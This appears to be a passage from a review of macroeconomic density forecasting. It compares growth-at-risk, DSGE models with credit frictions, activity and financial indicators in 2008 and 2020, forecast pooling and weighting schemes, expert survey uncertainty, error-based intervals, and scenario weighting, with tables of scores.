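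*Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compared growth-at-risk with GARCH, which uses past forecast errors and no financial data. In out-of-sample forecasts for 24 countries, GARCH did about as well as quantile regressions using financial conditions and other risk indicators, and if anything slightly better. This suggests that much of what growth-at-risk captures is the tendency of turbulent quarters to follow one another.

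Adrian and colleagues compared financial conditions with current growth alone, whereas the critics compared them with fuller activity data or a model with changing volatility, so their results are compatible. A forecaster who has only GDP data can gain from adding a financial index, but one whose model already includes monthly data and changing volatility has little reason to expect a large improvement.

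### Credit frictions in structural models

Unlike quantile regressions, some DSGE models explain why tight credit should harm growth. They do so by including financial frictions, which are obstacles that limit borrowing or make it costly. In *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, Kolasa and Rubaszek (2013) added two kinds of friction to a standard model of the US economy.

In the version with firm frictions, banks charge firms a premium because some borrowers will default and checking their accounts is expensive. When losses reduce a firm's own funds, the premium rises and investment falls. This version adds data on business loans and the corporate credit spread. In the version with housing frictions, some households can borrow only against the value of their homes. It adds data on house prices, residential investment, mortgage loans and mortgage spreads.

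Kolasa and Rubaszek scored forecasts of output, consumption, investment, hours worked, prices, wages and the interest rate from 1990 to 2010. They also report average scores for the seven quarters from late 2007 to mid-2009. Subtracting those quarters from the full-sample totals gives the results for the rest, which include the mild recession of 2001. The table shows each model's average log score minus that of the standard model, so a positive number means the model with frictions scored better.

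| Forecast | Firm frictions, 2007-2009 | Firm frictions, other quarters | Housing frictions, 2007-2009 | Housing frictions, other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, one quarter | +0.13 | −0.08 | +0.41 | −0.09 |
| Output, one year | +0.68 | +0.02 | +1.39 | −0.16 |
| Investment, one quarter | −0.26 | −0.51 | +0.84 | −0.03 |
| Investment, one year | +0.74 | −0.20 | +1.29 | +0.01 |
| All seven variables, one quarter | −0.75 | −0.66 | +0.10 | −0.41 |
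| All seven variables, one year | +1.60 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Both kinds of friction improved the output forecasts in the recession, especially a year ahead. At other times they mostly lowered the scores, and over the full period the losses one quarter ahead for all seven variables were statistically significant. For output one year ahead, the housing model gained about 9.7 points in the seven recession quarters and lost about 12 in the other 74 quarters.

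The gains in the recession came more from wider densities than from foreseeing the collapse. One year ahead, the housing model's root mean squared error for output was only 3 percent below the standard model's, but its density was on average 34 percent wider over the full period. With a forecast error of typical size for the recession, the extra width alone would account for about 0.9 points of the 1.39-point gain in the log score.

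Firm frictions made investment respond so quickly that the standard deviation of its one-quarter density almost doubled, and its point forecasts also became worse. This is a weakness in forecasting the variable through which credit is supposed to affect the economy. The title of Amburgey and McCracken (2023), *Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk*, points to the same channel.

This comparison may understate the value of credit spreads. Each forecast used data only up to the previous quarter, but a forecaster in December 2008 could see how far spreads had risen in the fourth quarter, well before the first GDP estimate at the end of January. A model that includes the current spread can lower its forecast before figures on output and investment are published.

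### Financial and activity data in early 2020

The pandemic tested whether financial markets would react quickly to a shock that began elsewhere. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues compared forecasts made on the first business day of February, March and April 2020. The density for the first quarter hardly moved without financial data, since the latest surveys and activity figures covered only February. Adding financial data shifted it toward lower growth at the beginning of April, but none of the forecasts came close to the first estimate for that quarter, which showed GDP falling at an annual rate of 4.8 percent.

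Financial data had a larger advantage in April 2020 than in the previous crisis because the economy had stopped within weeks. In January 2009, when the model updated its estimate for late 2008, activity data for October and November already showed a fall in output, and financial data for December only confirmed it. In 2020, March was the first bad month, and for a few days markets were the only source of information about it. Even so, markets showed clear warning signs only from late February, days before several US states took drastic measures.

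The size of the fall showed up only in activity data. In *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) used data available at the end of April 2020 in regressions that predict quarterly GDP from one monthly indicator at a time. Industrial production had fallen by 5.6 percent in March, and the models using it showed GDP shrinking at an average annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first quarter. The models using the Chicago Fed's financial index showed growth of 3.0 percent. Foroni and colleagues think this index stayed favorable because governments and central banks had acted so quickly to support the economy.

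Industrial production was also the better predictor in the financial crisis. For forecasts covering the third quarter of 2008 to mid-2013, combining the models that used industrial production gave a root mean squared error 34 percent below that of a regression on past GDP alone. The reduction was 16 percent with employment, 10 percent with the credit spread and 8 percent with the financial index. These are point forecasts made with revised data, so they do not show which indicator would have given the best density forecast.

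Updating forecasts more often helped only once there was news to include. Foroni and colleagues report that Carriero, Clark and Marcellino updated their forecasts of tail risk every week, but the forecasts for the first quarter of 2020 changed greatly only when data for March began to arrive. Both quantile regressions and BVARs with stochastic volatility had trouble capturing the depth of the recession. Forecasts can also move too far in response to timely data, as those from Schorfheide and Song's model did after the April collapse.

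A tool for frequent monitoring must also avoid false alarms. *Nowcasting Recession Risk* links current estimates of recession risk to growth-at-risk and compares them with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The model and the survey identify downturns about equally well, but the model is better at identifying expansions.

### Correcting forecasts with errors from the last crisis

As mentioned earlier, Foroni and colleagues corrected their 2020 forecasts with their models' errors from the financial crisis. The models had underestimated the depth of that recession and overestimated the speed of the recovery. The correction is simple:

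corrected forecast = original forecast + error at the same horizon in 2008-2011

where the error is the actual growth rate minus the forecast. If a model had forecast 1 percent growth for late 2008 and growth was −5, the correction subtracts 6 points from the corresponding forecast for 2020. An alternative was to re-estimate the models using only data from around the financial crisis. The table shows the average forecasts for the first quarter of 2020, when the first estimate of growth was −4.8 percent.

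| Monthly indicator | Original | Corrected with crisis errors | Re-estimated on 2008-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Employment | +2.0 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | +1.2 |
| Stock market volatility (VIX) | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Purchasing managers' survey | +2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions index | +3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

On average, the original forecasts missed by 5.6 points, the corrected ones by 3.2 and the re-estimated ones by 3.6. The correction made the forecast from industrial production worse, because several of those models had been too pessimistic about the third quarter of 2008. One quarter is very little evidence for choosing a method, and both adjustments required the forecaster to decide that a crisis had begun.

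The correction's weakness shows in later quarters. Foroni and colleagues applied it to median forecasts made before the end of March 2020 in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The outcomes for the second and third quarters are the figures from Ho used earlier.

| Quarter of 2020 | Survey | Corrected survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.7 | −1.7 | −4.8 |
| Second | +2.1 | −7.4 | −33 |
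| Third | +2.0 | −4.1 | +38 |

The correction moved the forecasts in the right direction for two quarters, but by far too little for the second. It moved them in the wrong direction for the third quarter because output had continued to fall at the same stage of the financial crisis.

Foroni and colleagues justified comparing the two crises on the grounds that both involved large shocks and a sharp rise in uncertainty. They noted that the causes differed and that financial conditions had deteriorated less in 2020. Their corrected forecasts, based on industrial production and employment, implied that GDP might not regain its pre-pandemic level even by the end of 2022, but GDP reached that level before the end of 2021.

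The correction also made the models' forecasts more similar. A single common component explained 65 percent of the variation among the original forecasts and more than 94 percent after the correction. The correction added the same past recession to every forecast, so their greater similarity was not evidence that the slow recovery they predicted had become more likely.

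## Combined forecasts and expert judgement

Forecasters who don't know which model will perform best in the next crisis can combine several density forecasts instead of choosing one. They can also rely on experts, who react to news that isn't in any model's data, such as a lockdown.

### Averaging densities

The linear pool is a weighted average of densities:

pool(y) = w f(y) + (1 − w) g(y)

where f and g are two forecast densities and the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Disagreement widens the pool, because its variance equals the average variance of the forecasts plus the variance of their means. Two normal forecasts with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 give a pool with a standard deviation of 2.2. Averaging their quantiles instead gives a normal density with a standard deviation of only 1.

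An equally weighted average of two density forecasts gives the outcome at least half the density that the better forecast gives it. Its log score is therefore at most log 2, or 0.69, below the better forecast's, however badly the other does. With 14 forecasts, its log score is at most log 14, or 2.6, below the best one's.

Researchers can also estimate the weights from past performance. Stephen Hall and James Mitchell pioneered the use of log scores for this in 2007, and John Geweke and Gianni Amisano used them to combine five models of stock returns in 2011. Log-score-optimal weights maximize the pool's own past log score:

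Σ log [w f(y(t)) + (1 − w) g(y(t))]

Bayesian model averaging instead gives each model a weight proportional to the exponential of its total past log score, if all models start with equal weight. With enough data, one model usually ends up with nearly all the weight, whereas weights chosen to maximise the combined forecast's past log score can stay spread across several models.

Suppose a forecaster combines the narrow and wide forecasts from the scoring example. Both have a mean of 2 percent, but their standard deviations are 2 and 10. Growth is 2.5 percent for 40 quarters and then −30 percent. The table compares four ways of setting the weights. The switching weights assume a 5 percent chance each quarter that the better model changes.

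| Weights | On the narrow forecast, before | Log score, calm quarter | Log score, crisis quarter | On the narrow forecast, after | Next quarter, if calm | Next quarter, if −30 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | −2.15 | −9.0 | 0.50 | −2.15 | −9.0 |
| Log-score-optimal | 1.00 | −1.64 | −129.6 | 0.97 | −1.67 | −11.8 |
| Bayesian averaging | 1.00 | −1.64 | −71.5 | 0.00 | −3.22 | −8.3 |
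| Switching | 0.94 | −1.69 | −11.1 | 0.05 | −3.05 | −8.4 |

The estimated weights change only after a shock has hurt the combined forecast. After forty calm quarters, the log-score-optimal pool gives the wide forecast no weight, so its loss in the shock is as large as the narrow forecast's. Bayesian averaging keeps a tiny weight on the wide forecast, shifts almost all the weight to it after the shock, and then needs another 37 calm quarters to return to even weights.

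In every calm quarter, equal weights score about half a point lower than the narrow forecast alone. Over all 41 quarters, though, their total log score is −95, compared with −137 for the wide forecast alone and −195 for the narrow one. Putting only a small weight on the wide forecast reduces the loss in calm quarters, as the earlier scoring example showed, and the pool that maximises the log score gives it only 3 percent after the crisis. No choice of weights helps if every forecast in the pool is narrow.

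### Weights that move over time

The switching weights are a simple version of a dynamic pool. In 2016 Marco Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Frank Schorfheide proposed a smoother one, in which the weight follows a persistent random process:

w(t) = Φ(x(t)), with x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + shock

where Φ, the normal distribution function, keeps the weight between 0 and 1. They combined two DSGE models of US output growth and inflation, one with financial frictions and one without. The model with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones, and the weights moved between them quickly enough to improve on equal and fixed weights in real time.

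Time-varying weights, like drifting volatility, work better in a long crisis than in a brief collapse. In a brief collapse, they shift toward the wide forecast just as it stops being useful. In the example, the narrow forecast's weight recovers from 0.05 to 0.59 after two calm quarters and to 0.84 after three.

In *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*, Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) use regression trees to set the weights based on information such as past scores, an index of policy uncertainty or financial conditions. Their method regresses the outcome on draws from each forecast density, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. An intercept and an error term allow the combined density to cover values that every forecaster considered improbable, which a linear pool cannot do.

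They tested this on two sets of forecasts that cover both crises. The first contains 14 forecasters' densities for euro area growth two quarters ahead, from the European Central Bank's (ECB) *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, for mid-2005 to early 2021. The second contains forecasts of US inflation from 56 small models, for 2000-2022. The benchmark was a combination whose weights follow random walks.

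For euro area growth, the point forecasts differed in accuracy by only around 3 percent, but many of the tree-based densities had a significantly better CRPS. This advantage arose toward the end of the financial crisis. For US inflation, the advantage came mainly from the surge after the lockdowns, when the tree-based densities shifted toward higher inflation much sooner.

The growth results give little support for weights that follow the business cycle. The best version used only each forecaster's average past scores, which keeps the weights constant within each estimation sample, and constant weights without trees were also competitive. In both applications, a single tree nearly always beat a sum of 250, which suggests that weights should change rarely. For US inflation, the best version used all the available information, but after the pandemic its weights changed because of a simple time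 trend. A break at a given date can be estimated only with data from after that date.

### When the forecasters come and go

A pooled survey forecast can also change because different people respond. Suppose three forecasters each give inflation a standard deviation of 0.5 points, with means of 2, 2 and 4 percent. Their equally weighted pool has a standard deviation of 1.07 points. If the third forecaster skips a round, the pool's standard deviation falls to 0.5, although no forecaster has become more certain.

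Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, combine forecasts from the ECB survey, where more than half of the forecasters do not take part regularly. Their method keeps an estimate of each absent forecaster's view. When a forecaster leaves, it moves some of their weight to others whose forecasts usually move with theirs, shifts the rest to an intercept, and widens the combined density to reflect the lost information.

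The test covered one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 16 forecasters over 57 quarters, beginning in 2010, so it excludes the financial crisis. Relative to equal weights, the new method gained 32 to 33 log-score points in total and lowered the root mean squared error by 7 to 8 percent. Carrying forward absent forecasters' last answers lost 8 points. The new method fell behind at times in the middle of the sample, and most of its gain came from the pandemic and the inflation surge.

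Better treatment of absences may explain only part of that gain. During the surge, the method moved weight sharply from the forecasters to the intercept, which can follow inflation upward by itself. When Johnson and colleagues assumed that forecasters' views were uncorrelated, so that an absent forecaster's weight went entirely to the intercept, the log-score gain was still 30 to 31 points, but the point forecasts became about 13 to 16 percent worse than those from equal weights. Passing weight to similar forecasters therefore improved the centre of the density but added little to its log score. No comparison isolates the effect of the treatment of absences, because the standard version of the method requires a fixed panel.

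### How quickly experts widened their ranges

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has asked professional forecasters to assign probabilities to different growth outcomes since 2001. One measure of their uncertainty is half the width of the middle 68 percent of each forecaster's distribution, averaged across the panel. For current-year growth, this measure rose from the start of the financial crisis until 2012, well after the crisis had passed. The euro area's debt crisis may explain part of the later rise.

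In 2020 the same measure jumped at once from the low levels of 2018 and 2019 to slightly above its level in the financial crisis. Uncertainty about growth in the following year reached a record high. Yet the panel disagreed less about current-year growth than it had in the financial crisis, so disagreement would have been a poor substitute for the forecasters' stated uncertainty.

The Singapore panel's uncertainty about inflation stayed almost flat through 2021. Its forecasts for the current year were below 1 percent, and it underpredicted inflation. The forecasters had recognized a large shock to output but did not expect it to make inflation less predictable.

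During the pandemic, nearly all of the panel's growth and inflation forecasts lay within the government's published ranges. In the financial crisis, the share of growth forecasts outside those ranges did not differ significantly from half. The forecasters may have followed the government or relied on the same information. Either way, averaging reduces error less when forecasts share the same errors.

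The ranges in a questionnaire can limit what experts express about extreme outcomes. In early 1999, the lowest range in the ECB survey covered all growth below zero, so respondents could not distinguish a mild recession from a collapse. The ECB moved the ranges after both crises. Any score for an extreme outcome depends partly on how researchers close the open-ended range. Chernis and colleagues extended it by two standard deviations of past growth.

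Experts' ranges were often poorly calibrated outside crises too. Ankargren (2020), in *Time-Varying Macroeconomic Forecast Uncertainty*, cites Michael Clements's work on the US survey and a study of central banks' inflation forecasts by Malte Knüppel and Guido Schultefrankenfeld. Both found that forecasters' ranges were too wide at short horizons and too narrow at longer ones. An earlier study by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found little statistical value in the balance of upside and downside risks published by the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank.

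### Learning uncertainty from forecast revisions

A statistical model can supply the width while experts supply the centre. The usual approach is to measure the spread of past forecast errors, but the error in a one-year forecast is known only after a year. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2017), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, developed a method that responds sooner. It splits each error into parts:

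forecast error = error in the final estimate + sum of the revisions made before it

The final estimate here is the forecast made in the target quarter. Revisions to forecasts for future quarters are visible immediately, so a model with stochastic volatility can treat large revisions as a sign of higher uncertainty. For survey forecasts, this approach measured uncertainty more accurately than a model with constant variance.

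Ankargren applied the method to forecasts from Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research, a government agency. In December 2019 the institute expected Swedish GDP to grow by 0.2 percent in the second quarter of 2020. It revised the forecast to −6.3 percent on April 1, −11.2 percent on April 29 and −9.5 percent in June. The model's densities were narrower than usual in December, so they showed no increased risk. But by April 1, before official statistics had recorded the slump, the 90 percent interval ran from about −11 to −1 percent.

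During the pandemic, the growth densities from this model had better log scores than normal densities with constant variance. The unemployment results were mixed. Constant variance scored better for the forecasts of April 1 and mid-June, which were close to the outcome. But the outcome was more than seven standard deviations from the centre of the April 29 forecast, and an error that large lowers a normal density's log score by at least 24 points.

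In 2014-2019, the changing-variance model also beat constant-variance normal densities, but it did not always beat a Student-t distribution for growth. Its growth intervals were still too wide, and the 90 percent intervals contained every outcome at almost every horizon. The method also depends on forecasters revising their central forecasts, so it cannot detect when they become less certain without making a revision.

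Central banks that based their ranges on past forecast errors had to depart from their usual practice in the pandemic. The Riksbank replaced its single forecast with two scenarios in April 2020. In June the ECB published its projections without the usual ranges, explaining that past errors could not indicate the current uncertainty.

### Intervals from past errors after 2020

Many official forecasts still include no measure of uncertainty. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, found none in the main forecast reports of the Canadian, French and German central banks. They propose a simple way to build intervals around the IMF's point forecasts from its past errors. For each country, variable and horizon, they rank the absolute errors of the last 11 years. The third-largest error is the half-width of the 80 percent interval,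 and the middle one is the half-width of the 50 percent interval.

This rule reacts slowly to an extreme year. Suppose the 11 errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 points, and a new error of 10 replaces the 0.4. The half-width of the 80 percent interval rises only from 1.5 to 2.0, whereas it would rise from 1.7 to 4.2 if the interval were based on a normal distribution and the root mean squared error.

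Becker and colleagues evaluated the intervals with a proper score that grades both width and misses:

interval score = width + [2/(1 − τ)] × distance by which the outcome falls outside

where τ is the stated coverage. At 80 percent, each point outside the interval costs 10. The table shows weighted averages over the 50 and 80 percent intervals for 2020-2023, where lower is better. The comparison model is a constant-variance BVAR.

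| Forecast made in | GDP, IMF-based | GDP, BVAR | Inflation, IMF-based | Inflation, BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn of the same year | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Spring of the same year | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Autumn of the year before | 2.51 | 2.67 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| Spring of the year before | 2.51 | 3.24 | 2.24 | 1.42 |

For GDP, the IMF-based intervals did better at three of the four horizons. The rule behind them barely reacted to the enormous errors of 2020, so the intervals did not stay too wide for years after errors became moderate. For inflation, the IMF-based intervals did worse at every horizon except the shortest. They were already narrow and widened too little when errors grew. Only 24 percent of the IMF-based 80 percent intervals made in the spring of the year before contained the inflation outcome, compared with 80 percent of those from the BVAR.

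Slow adjustment cannot explain all of these differences, because the forecasts also had different centres. The scores come from only 25 country-year combinations, and the countries shared the same shocks. Over the whole test period, 2013-2023, the IMF-based intervals had coverage close to the stated levels and performed about as well as the time-series models or better. That period excludes the financial crisis, when slow adjustment might have done more harm.

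For growth and inflation in the G7, averaging the quantiles of the IMF-based forecasts and two time-series models did about as well as using the IMF-based method alone. Becker and colleagues also cite several studies in which densities built from past forecast errors matched or beat the probabilities experts gave in the US and ECB surveys. Experts' point forecasts may therefore be more useful than their stated probabilities.

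### Giving scenarios a probability

Forecasters can use scenarios to describe events that have never occurred and so are missing from past forecast errors. The Riksbank did not give probabilities for its two scenarios, so nobody could score them as a density. To turn scenarios into a density, a forecaster has to give each one a probability and a spread and add it to the pool.

Suppose a forecaster puts 98 percent of the weight on the narrow forecast and 2 percent on a scenario. The table compares the combined forecast's log scores when the scenario is a recession, with a mean of −6.3 percent and a standard deviation of 2, and when it is a collapse, with a mean of −30 percent and a standard deviation of 10.

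| Forecast | Growth of 2.5 | Growth of −6.3 | Growth of −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast alone | −1.64 | −10.2 | −129.6 |
| With recession scenario | −1.66 | −5.5 | −75.7 |
| With collapse scenario | −1.66 | −9.4 | −7.1 |

The probability assigned to a collapse scenario does not have to be accurate. If the true chance of a collapse is 0.5 percent a quarter, stating 2 percent lowers the score by less than 0.01 points a quarter on average. The scenario's location and spread matter much more, since a scenario modelled on an ordinary recession still gives a score of −75.7 when output collapses.

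Moramarco (2021), in *Optimal Regime-Switching Density Forecasts*, tested scenarios from the Federal Reserve's 2015-2018 bank stress tests in forecasts of US growth one quarter ahead from 1978 to mid-2017. He combined 13 versions of a model that switches between regimes. Some versions took their average growth rates from the stress-test scenarios. In the most severe 2018 scenario, growth averaged −6.3 percent over the first year.

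From the end of 1990 until 2006, weights chosen to maximize the log score over the previous ten years were zero for the versions based on the Fed's scenarios. The weight on these versions began to rise in 2007 and peaked at 61 percent in 2010, after the recession had ended. Weights chosen to improve calibration instead put at least 75 percent on these versions from 2009 to 2017. PIT values from the calibration-based weights passed tests of even spread and independence, while those from equal weights failed the test of even spread.

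Moramarco found that optimizing the weights improved accuracy only a little. But he measured accuracy by the average density the forecasts assigned to the outcome, without taking logarithms, and this measure can reward overconfidence. The Fed also wrote its scenarios years after the financial crisis, so their weight in 2010 shows that a severe scenario would have been useful, but not that a forecaster in 2006 would have included one.
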